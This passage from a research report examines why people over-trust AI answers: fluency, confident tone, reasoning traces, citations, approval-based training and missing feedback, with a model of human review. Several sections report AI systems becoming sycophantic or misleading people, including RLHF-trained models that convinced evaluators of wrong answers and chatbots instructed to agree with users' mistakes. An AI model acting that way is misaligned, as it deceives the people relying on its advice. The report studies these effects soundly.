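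Knowledge doesn't fully protect people from the influence of fluency. Maynard cites a 2015 study by Fazio and colleagues in which fluency influenced judgments of truth even when participants had knowledge that contradicted a statement. A 2017 study found that the effect persisted after explicit warnings.

Technical vocabulary makes a text harder to read, so it must win trust in a different way from fluency. According to *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, its effect depends on what a reader thinks expertise looks like. Readers who equate science with knowing its terminology take dense jargon as a sign of trustworthiness. A contract review can win trust in both ways, because short headings make it easy to follow and phrases such as "consequential loss" make it sound like a lawyer's work.

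The fluency experiments are older than today's chatbots, and Maynard says nobody has yet tested his hypothesis directly. He describes it as a source of predictions, and he expects the effect to be weaker when users have been warned, know the subject, are comparing several sources or know the decision is important. The procurement manager knows her decision is important, but she may not meet any of the other conditions.

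Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable than others, partly because they use AI more and partly because they trust themselves to notice problems. Knowledge of the subject does seem to help. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*) found that AI explanations led laypeople to over-trust the system's advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. This doesn't settle Maynard's question, because a sophisticated user may still know little about the subject they are asking about.

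### Confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much readers can learn from an AI answer when they lack the knowledge to judge it. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, with an AI system's answer to every question, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some saw multiple-choice questions, from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. All of these models are now old.

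In the first experiment, participants saw the explanations that the models produced by default. The researchers calculated how often a participant would give a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The participants scored about 59 or 60 per cent, so the explanations helped a little, but the models' own internal probabilities scored between 75 and 78 per cent. The explanations left out most of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

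In the second experiment, the researchers had the models express three levels of confidence: "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". Participants' belief rose with each level, for every model and both types of question. They understood the words, but a model would produce "I am sure" on request, whatever its internal probability.

When the researchers kept only the cases in which the confidence of the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' confidence became better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone can therefore be evidence that an answer is right if the developer ties tone to accuracy, but a reader can't tell from the text whether the developer has done so.

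Confident wording may also make people less likely to notice mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one AI explanation each, justifying a moral judgment about an image and a short description. They planted errors in most of the explanations and varied the tone by changing a few words, using "might" and "seems" to hedge and "definitely" and "obvious" to sound confident. Participants reported an error in 50 per cent of cases when the tone was hedged, 47 per cent when it was neutral and 40.5 per cent when it was confident.

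Those figures probably overstate the loss of scrutiny. Participants reported errors in about 58 per cent of the flawed explanations on average, so the lower figures for each tone appear to include the explanations without errors. Some of the drop may therefore be in false alarms. Still, the participants showed no sign of noticing the effect. Their average trust in the system was 2.70 out of 7 with both the neutral and the confident tone, so a company that surveyed its staff about their trust in an AI system would have missed the effect.

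### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations in the same experiment. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the system was. Participants believed the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the bare answers. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

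*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found no such effect of length. Participants agreed with the AI in 88.7 per cent of their decisions when they saw no reasoning, 90.0 per cent with brief reasoning and 90.7 per cent with extensive reasoning. The difference between brief and extensive reasoning was not reliable. The other study measured belief rather than agreement, but both suggest that having some explanation matters. The evidence that a longer explanation has an additional effect is weaker.

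In another phase of that study, participants had a piece of information that the AI lacked, and the researchers told them so. They agreed with the AI less often, as they should have, but showing them the AI's reasoning raised agreement from 77.3 per cent to more than 81 per cent. This is a problem for Lange's rule that users should reconsider when they have reasons the system did not take into account, because the participants knew they had such a reason and the explanation still made them somewhat more likely to agree.

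### Displayed reasoning

Many current AI systems generate a long intermediate text before they answer, and show users that text or a summary of it. This text, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, resembles the working a pupil writes in an exam. A pupil's working would be good evidence that they understood the problem, but Marchal and colleagues pointed out that the steps an AI system shows may not be the ones that produced its answer.

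Lack and colleagues argue that these displays encourage people to defer to AI when they shouldn't. They say that text such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection" makes the system look like something that thinks, and that users defer because they also believe it is more capable than they are. Appearing to think would not be enough on its own, since people wouldn't ask just anyone to interpret a contract. The paper reviews existing research without adding an experiment, so its claims about displayed reasoning rest largely on argument. It does describe a study of medical AI in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and reported thinking that "the model must know something I don't".

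*Watching AI Think* (2026) tested chatbots in help-seeking situations and found that visible "thinking" affected how competent, warm and empathetic they seemed. Participants described a chatbot without it as unengaging and felt it had made minimal effort. Displayed thinking thus makes an answer appear to have taken effort, and the effort behind good prose is part of what made it informative.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such displays help people who cannot check an answer. The 125 participants were high-school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but not enough to solve most of the problems, which came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.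 There were five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

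The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but its figures for traces don't support this. Participants who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so the trace seems to have helped them. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points. Each figure rests on about 100 judgments, and a difference that small could easily be chance. So could the seven-point improvement from showing both sides, though the idea is promising.

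Participants' ratings of the traces may help to explain the result. They accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful. Yet their judgments were correct more often when they found the trace unhelpful (67 per cent, compared with 56 per cent). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace seems to have been a useful warning.

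The one-sided arguments contained fewer such warnings. Participants rated them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the traces. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they could not have shown this. Rewriting an explanation to read better can make it less informative if it removes warnings. Many commercial systems show users a tidied summary of the trace, although the summaries in this experiment did not make participants more likely to accept wrong answers.

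Omissions can be harder to notice than other errors. Park and colleagues planted contradictions, invented details and omissions in explanations. Participants reported an error in 69 per cent of the explanations with contradictions and 66 per cent of those with invented details, but only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 15 per cent of the explanations that had none. People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a flawless explanation.

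Omissions were also the most common fault when the researchers examined explanations from six AI models, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the explanations. Some of the omitted steps may have been too obvious to mention. But a contract review that never mentions a dangerous clause has the same kind of fault, and the procurement manager would notice the omission only if they knew which clauses worry lawyers.

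### Citations

A reference suggests that someone has read a source and found support in it. Providing one used to take some work, as did writing good prose. Lack and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and colleagues, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, as evidence that people can trust an answer more when it appears to have support, even if the supporting material is random.

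Other research is more encouraging. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) that used general-knowledge questions. In it, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The two findings are compatible if references help people who open them and only reassure those who don't. Most people may not open them. Lack and colleagues cite research on Google's AI-written search summaries in which fewer than 1 per cent of users clicked through to a source.

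For the manager, a footnote to a court judgment may be the most persuasive thing in the review. It is precise, it looks like a lawyer's work, and it gives her a source to check, although she could only partly check it.

### Training on approval

Cues such as fluency could arise in a language model's answers by accident, because the model learns to continue text and most of that text is fluent. Developers then train the model further on people's reactions, which can strengthen the cues.

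In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. This rewards accuracy when the people choosing can tell which answer is right, but otherwise it rewards whatever makes an answer look right to them.

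A model might draft two answers about clause 14. One states that the limit is enforceable. The other states that it probably is, unless the supplier concealed a defect, and that clause 22 may complicate matters. A lawyer might choose the second, but someone without legal training may well choose the first because it seems clearer and more helpful. Thousands of choices like that would train the model to leave out the qualifications.

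Maynard reports that Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that both human evaluators and reward models preferred convincingly written answers that agreed with the user over correct ones in a non-trivial fraction of cases. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training the models on human approval made their answers more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted more of the wrong ones. Those models are dated, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems.

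In April 2025 a similar problem reached the public. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it had made the model excessively agreeable. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) report OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting this tendency. Like the procurement manager, ChatGPT users can say whether they liked an answer but often can't tell whether it was right.

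Developers can avoid rewarding good writing over accuracy when software can verify the answer, as it can for many mathematical and programming tasks. But software can't verify whether a court would enforce a contract clause, so developers need evaluators who know the law, and even a lawyer in a hurry can prefer the better-written of two answers.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, also makes an AI system's answers seem more credible than they are, because agreement from an independent adviser would normally be a reason for more confidence. If the manager says she thinks the contract is safe, and the system would have agreed with her whatever she thought, its agreement is no better as evidence than the followers' agreement with their guru in Goldman's example. She may not realise that the system is repeating her own opinion.

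Bo and colleagues tested how an agreeable chatbot affects novices. They asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program had four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on it with a chatbot. Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a less agreeable one for the other. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1, but the researchers instructed the agreeable one to go along with the student's mistaken ideas.

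With the less agreeable chatbot, students on average closed 49 per cent of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's score. With the agreeable chatbot they closed 5 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought similar numbers of mistaken ideas to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar extent. But they relied on unhelpful advice in 47 per cent of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3 per cent with the other.

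One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a mistaken idea and received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it. The student spent several rounds trying to get the code to run and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but thought the less agreeable one had offered more alternative ideas and improved the program more. When the researchers asked about differences, 17 of the 24 students mentioned nothing related to agreement. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the poor results came from asking uninformed questions.

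Many of the students said they had noticed overly agreeable chatbots in everyday life, and some treated an upbeat tone as a warning sign. Tone may be the wrong thing to watch for, because a chatbot can agree with a mistaken idea in a sober tone, and someone listening for flattery will miss it.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of switching to an ordinary chatbot. A separate AI model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so the less agreeable one had help that an ordinary chatbot would lack. The researchers also encouraged students to state their theories, which gave the other chatbot something to agree with. With only 24 students, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference was large.

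Asking the system to reconsider is unreliable. Some of the students said they typed "are you sure?", and one pointed out that this only helps people who know the field. In *Honest Non-Signals*, Mishra (2026) discusses a chatbot that seemed to confess after a user accused it of problematic behaviour. He argues that the confession was no evidence of what had happened earlier, because an apology is the likely continuation of a conversation in which someone complains. If the manager challenges the review and the system apologises and reverses its answer on clause 14, the apology gives her no reason to prefer the new answer.

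## Why experience often fails to correct misplaced trust

Trusting a source too much does little lasting harm if using it reveals the mistake. Someone who over-trusts a satnav ends up in the wrong street and trusts it less next time. The procurement manager rarely gets such a correction, because she usually discovers a bad contract review only if the two companies have a dispute. Suppose 5 reviews in 100 are bad, and one bad review in ten leads to a dispute. She will see a failure about once in 200 contracts, which is once a decade if she signs 20 a year. If a bad review instead leads her to turn down a safe contract, she will probably never find out.

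What she lacks is outcome feedback, which means learning, after a decision, whether the answer it rested on was correct.

### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much outcome feedback matters, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked what happens to the water level in a swimming pool if someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It falls, because the rock displaces more water in the canoe than on the bottom.) Only 19 per cent of people answered this correctly in a trial run, and participants averaged about 49 per cent on the whole set, no better than guessing.

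Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never saw it.

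The first two experiments had 123 and 128 psychology students, and the fifth conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure of. The third experiment had 420 students, who were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. Its fifth conversation was about the question each student had most confidently answered correctly, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, regardless of its record. The table shows how many participants ended up with the adviser's answer.

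| Participants in the fifth conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. Even after the bad adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 48 per cent of students gave up a correct answer they had been about 95 per cent sure of to follow its advice. The figure for the good adviser was 38 per cent, and the gap could easily be chance.

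Feedback did not fully protect people either. Among unsure students who had just seen the adviser fail four times, 61 per cent still took its advice. The 67 per cent figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because those students took wrong advice from a previously reliable adviser, and even well-calibrated trust cannot prevent that.

People's trust in the adviser was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable.

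Earlier research on human advice was more encouraging. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, and Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung reported something similar in 2021. But Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants estimated the dates of historical events, and someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed still knows that 1450 is far off. A two-choice question gives no such clue, and a language model can explain away an answer that looks odd. Whether a court would enforce clause 14 is more like the two-choice questions, at least for someone who doesn't know the law.

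### Human advisers, and the limits of the experiments

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones, using American adults recruited online, some of whom advised the others. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. When an adviser first disagreed with them, people switched to the adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time if it was an AI and 50 per cent if it was a person. By the fifth conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of people, and an AI that had been right half the time persuaded 55 per cent. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

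The human advisers were ordinary participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers had assigned them, often about physics they didn't understand, so this result does not show that people would believe a chatbot over a lawyer. Even when arguing for the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. When feedback confirmed that such an adviser had been right, the explanation might still have made it look like luck.

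The students in the first three experiments had five short conversations in a single session, which is very different from using a system at work for a year. The fourth experiment used older adults but always gave them feedback, so the finding that people do not adjust without it comes only from the students. The assigned positions could bias the results in either direction. A model arguing to win is probably more persuasive than one that makes a mistake, but an adviser that is always wrong should be far easier to catch than one that is wrong once in 20 answers.

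Participants also had no financial stake in their answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which payment helped only a little. The researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. People working alone were right 27 per cent of the time, and people with the AI only 9 per cent. Paying for accuracy raised the AI group's score to 16 per cent, still below that of people working alone.

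### How missed errors can raise trust

Missing feedback can also change how much a user trusts a system. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user's belief about an AI system is equivalent to having seen ten of its answers, eight right and two wrong. Statisticians write this as Beta(8, 2), and its mean is 8/10, so she expects the system to be right 80 per cent of the time. She then asks it 20 more questions, and it gets ten wrong.

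If she learns the truth about every answer, she adds ten right answers and ten wrong ones to her count:

(8 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 18/30 = 60%

Now suppose she notices only two of the ten errors and counts the other 18 answers as right:

(8 + 18) / (10 + 20) = 26/30 = 87%

Her trust has risen even though the system was wrong half the time. It would have fallen only if she had noticed at least five of the ten errors. Using the system for longer would make things worse, because her estimate will approach 90 per cent if she keeps missing eight errors in ten.

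Her arithmetic is correct, but she has treated the absence of a problem as evidence that an answer was right. If she had been able to check four of the 20 answers, found two right and two wrong, and left the other 16 out of her count, her estimate would have fallen to 10/14, or 71 per cent. Leaving out the unchecked answers takes some discipline, because an answer that caused no trouble feels like a success.

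It is not clear how often people make this mistake. Jones and colleagues found no general rise in trust among participants without feedback, perhaps because five conversations were too few or because people don't keep this kind of count.

Even people who do get full feedback adjust more slowly than the example suggests. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant for three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw whether the AI had been right. They also estimated how likely it was to be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the arithmetic above requires. At that rate,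 the user who learned the truth about all 20 answers would end up at about 70 per cent, not 60.

### Errors noticed in one's own field

Most people know at least one subject well enough to catch an AI system's mistakes in it. The procurement manager knows freight, so she would notice if the system gave her a ridiculous delivery time. Noticing that mistake ought to make her more careful about the system's legal advice.

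The novelist Michael Crichton thought newspaper readers often find a story about their own subject full of mistakes, then turn the page and believe the next story. He called this "Gell-Mann amnesia", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) mentions the idea and cites, among other sources, a blog post by Alan Mendelevich that applies it to language models, though a blog post is weak evidence for a claim about how people behave.

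The experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that people carry over only part of the lesson. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures, and participants did the tasks in different orders. If someone's estimate of the AI was 10 points lower at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 or 4 points lower. So if a bad week with freight questions lowered the manager's estimate by 20 points, she might trust the system's legal advice 6 to 8 points less. The real effect of experience could be smaller, because people inclined to trust automation tend to give higher estimates for every task.

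The researchers seem too strict in regarding any carry-over as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. If a system invents delivery times, that is some reason to suspect that it also invents law. The trouble is that good impressions carry over too. If the manager can see that a system writes excellent emails, she may also trust it on contracts, which she isn't able to judge.

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues offers some support for Crichton, because it shows that people can resist a source's mistakes without trusting the source less. In the first four conversations, students without feedback switched to the adviser's answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation, the students whose adviser had always been wrong were no more suspicious of it than the others. The researchers suggest that these students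 were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. All the questions were of a similar kind, so this is not evidence about separate fields.

The field may also matter in other ways. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) cites research showing that people look for different things in an AI system in healthcare, finance and law, and adds that it is unsettled whether the same failure damages trust equally in each. The claim that people forget errors when they change subject is plausible but not yet proven, and the evidence fits better with their partly forgetting them.

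### Overestimating one's own ability

A user can also overestimate her own skill. If fifty contracts have gone through without trouble, the manager may conclude that she has become good at judging contracts, even though she relied on the system's assessments and nobody tested them.

Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland studied how well people judge work they have done with AI. WBUR's *AI makes us overestimate our knowledge and performance* reports that participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Those who used AI scored about three points higher than those who didn't, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. People who do worst on a test without AI usually overestimate themselves most, but *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Helsinki research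 institute HIIT, reports that this pattern did not hold when people used AI. Nearly everyone overestimated their performance, and people who knew more about AI judged their own less accurately.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which discusses the same study, points out that two people can produce identical work with AI while understanding it to very different degrees. The one who understands less is also less able to find the errors. She can't tell this from the score, because it measures what she and the system did together.

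People may also lose sight of what they don't know. In the study described by The Next Web, 44 per cent of people working alone would admit ignorance, compared with 3 per cent of those with AI. Payment raised the AI group's figure only to 8 per cent. People may underestimate how often they ask AI for help, too. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants expected to use AI on 33 per cent of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47 per cent, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort.

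Other research has found that people underestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) had 704 people predict their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had worked with an ordinary AI assistant predicted about half a question too low on average, and those who had worked without AI about one question too low. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. This need not contradict the Finnish result, because predicting a final test score is different from judging work already done with AI. People may overrate the work they did with AI without believing that they have become more capable.

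*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge themselves when they routinely hand work to AI, and lists lack of feedback as one of the causes. If someone marked their results, they would soon discover the four-point gap.

Overconfidence does not always lead to overreliance. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, among participants with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, those more confident in themselves handed it fewer decisions. A manager who thinks she has learned contract law might start overruling the system, which would make her less accurate if the system is better than she is. Or she might keep agreeing with it and think she had checked its answers.

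### Do people trust algorithms too little?

In a well-known body of research, people trust algorithms too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do in their studies. A statistical model forecast better than people did. But participants who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". If it is the usual reaction to AI, the main risk is that people will reject good advice.

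Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". They gave people the same numerical advice and changed only its stated source, either an algorithm or other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

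A difference in method helps reconcile the two findings. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after seeing errors, whereas Logg's received advice without first watching the algorithm fail. Jones and colleagues found both reactions in one set of experiments, where trust started high and fell sharply once feedback exposed mistakes. In their comparison of advisers, a poor record reduced the AI's persuasiveness more than the humans', as algorithm aversion would predict. The AI that had been right half the time was 35 points less persuasive than the one that had always been right, while the gap for human advisers was only six points. But this larger drop did not necessarily leave people with too little trust in the AI, since the half-right AI still persuaded 55 per cent of them, no fewer than a human adviser with a perfect record.

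The slow adjustment that Biswas and colleagues measured also makes it unlikely that people generally overreact to a single mistake. But they do cite studies in which distrust spread widely. In one, a poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. Someone who had a bad experience with one chatbot may therefore refuse to use a much better one, and so never see evidence that would change her mind.

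Experts can be especially unforgiving of errors. In *SpheriCity* (2026), sustainability experts tested a chatbot that answered questions from a collection of reports. One of them noticed that it called Florida a city and brought Panama City into an answer about Southeast Asia. *SpheriCity* reports that such errors immediately damaged the experts' confidence, and that a single factual error was enough to disqualify a whole response. This evidence is qualitative and comes from people who knew the subject, so we can't infer much from it about how common the reaction is. The reaction may be reasonable, because a system that makes such errors may have made others that are harder to spot.

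Whether people trust AI too much or too little therefore depends heavily on which errors they can see. The manager might reject sound legal advice because the review misspelled the supplier's name, or sign a contract after a bad review because she saw no mistakes in it. An organisation could give her better evidence by collecting the outcomes of many contracts, but on her own she will tend to judge the system by its most visible mistakes, which may not be the most expensive.

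## What checking requires, and what a reviewer without the knowledge does to accuracy

A user can only see the mistakes she can check for, and some answers are much easier to check than others. Suppose the procurement manager asks an AI system to write a small program that calculates interest on late payments. She can't write programs, but she can run this one on last year's invoices and compare the results with the accounts department's figures. She has no similar test to run if she asks whether a court would enforce clause 14.

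*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper about university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check takes little effort and doesn't repeat the work behind the answer, while an unbounded check takes roughly the skill needed to produce the answer.

### Bounded checks

One of Osano's examples is about matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. For some lists, called eigenvectors, the matrix only multiplies every number by the same amount, called the eigenvalue. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and suppose an AI system claims that (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Applying the matrix gives

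2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1

Multiplying the list by the matrix leaves it unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1 and the AI's claim is wrong. Finding a matrix's eigenvectors requires setting up and solving an equation, but checking this eigenvector took four multiplications.

Osano is not quite consistent about who can run such a check. He first argues that a student who couldn't have produced the result can still confirm it, but later says that a student who couldn't construct the eigenvectors couldn't run the check. The earlier claim seems right about the arithmetic, which a twelve-year-old could do, but a twelve-year-old wouldn't know which arithmetic to do. Someone who knows the subject may have to point out that a quick check exists.

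Many bounded checks can expose a wrong answer but can't confirm a right one. If an AI system calculates that the probability of a late delivery is 1.3, the answer is wrong because probabilities can't exceed 1, but an answer of 0.3 may also be wrong. Opening a court judgment that the system cites has the same limit. A program that gets 50 old invoices right may still get the next one wrong if it is the first with a part payment.

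### Unbounded checks

Osano's contrasting example is a lake fishery. A common model of a fish stock is

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) − H

where P is the stock, r is how fast it grows when there are few fish, K is the most fish the lake can support, and H is the yearly catch. The largest catch the stock can sustain in this model is rK/4. If K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, that comes to 100 tonnes a year, and an AI system may well give 100 tonnes as the answer.

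A student could check the arithmetic and find no errors. But with a catch of exactly 100 tonnes, one bad year would send the stock towards zero. If the true value of r were 0.3, the limit would be only 75 tonnes, and a catch of 100 would wipe out the stock. Osano thinks a defensible answer would give a range below the maximum and state the assumptions. To see that, the student has to understand how the model behaves and ask whether it suits this lake.

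In the same way, a contract review can be accurate in every sentence and still apply a rule that doesn't suit this kind of supplier.

Osano argues that checking can take more skill than doing the work, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. The paper offers no experiment to support this, and it is probably not true of every task. Checking can also take the same skill and much less time. A lawyer might need a day to write a contract review from scratch and an hour to check one, so the AI system saves her most of a day. It saves the manager no time on this part of the job, because she could neither write the review nor check it.

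People without the skill to check something still form an opinion when asked to check it. Osano cites research by Annie and John Selden, who asked undergraduates to decide whether purported proofs proved a theorem. The students were often wrong and tended to judge by the format and symbols instead of the logic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, suggests that people also defer more when checking is harder. If so, the people least able to make unbounded checks give them the least scrutiny.

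### A simple model of review

How much a reviewer improves an AI system's answers depends on four numbers. The following model is this report's own and is little more than simple arithmetic.

- p is the probability that the AI's answer is right
- h is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects
- f is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects
- c is the probability that the replacement for a rejected answer is right.

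The right answers that the reviewer approves add p(1 − f) to the final accuracy. She rejects a share pf + (1 − p)h of all the answers, and a fraction c of the replacements are right. So:

Final accuracy = p(1 − f) + [pf + (1 − p)h]c

A reviewer has discrimination if she rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, which means that h is larger than f.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 contract reviews, of which 900 are right. A lawyer checks them and rejects 70 of the 100 wrong reviews (h = 0.7) and 90 of the 900 right ones (f = 0.1). She replaces all 160, and 128 of her replacements are right (c = 0.8). With the 810 right reviews she approved, 938 are now right, so accuracy rises from 90 to 93.8 per cent. She approved 840 of the AI's reviews in total, so a review she approves is 96.4 per cent likely to be right.

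Now suppose the reviewer can't tell good reviews from bad ones. She rejects 20 per cent of both (h = f = 0.2), perhaps because of their wording, and her replacements are right 60 per cent of the time. She rejects 20 wrong reviews and 180 right ones, and 120 of her 200 replacements are right. Together with the 720 right reviews she approved, that makes 840 out of 1,000, so she has reduced accuracy from 90 to 84 per cent. The 800 reviews she approved are 90 per cent accurate, the same as the full set before she checked it.

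One reviewer approved 84 per cent of the reviews and the other 80 per cent, but their approvals differ greatly in strength as evidence. In Goldman's terms, the weight of an approval is (1 − f)/(1 − h), the chance of approving a right answer divided by the chance of approving a wrong one. For the lawyer this is 0.9/0.3, or 3. For the other reviewer it is 1, which makes her a non-discriminating reflector, as likely to approve a wrong answer as a right one.

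### When review helps

A review process improves accuracy if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

(1 − p)hc > pf(1 − c)

or, rearranged,

h/f > [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − c)/c]

If the AI is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and the reviewer's replacements are right 80% of the time (c = 0.8), the reviewer improves accuracy only if she is more than 2.25 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The lawyer is seven times as likely. If c falls to 0.6, the ratio has to be above 6. The reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a ratio of 1, so a reviewer like her can improve accuracy only if her replacements are right more often than the AI's answers.

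The required ratio rises quickly as the AI gets better, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil. The same two reviewers would have these effects on different systems:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | With the lawyer's review | With review by someone without discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| 90% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| 99% | 97.6% | 91.2% |

Almost anyone can improve the accuracy of a system that is wrong half the time. But once the system is right more than about 96.6 per cent of the time, the lawyer makes its answers less accurate overall, unless she changes how she reviews them.

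### What the model leaves out

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If rejecting a sound review only delays a contract by two days, while approving a bad one costs £200,000, a reviewer who lowers accuracy could still save the company money.

The calculation also assumes the same accuracy, c, for every replacement answer. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, so the replacement is right only when the AI was wrong. Final accuracy is then p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h, and h/f has to exceed p/(1 − p) for reviewing to raise accuracy. On more open questions, the AI's mistakes may cluster on questions that are hard for people too, so replacements for its wrong answers could be less accurate than average.

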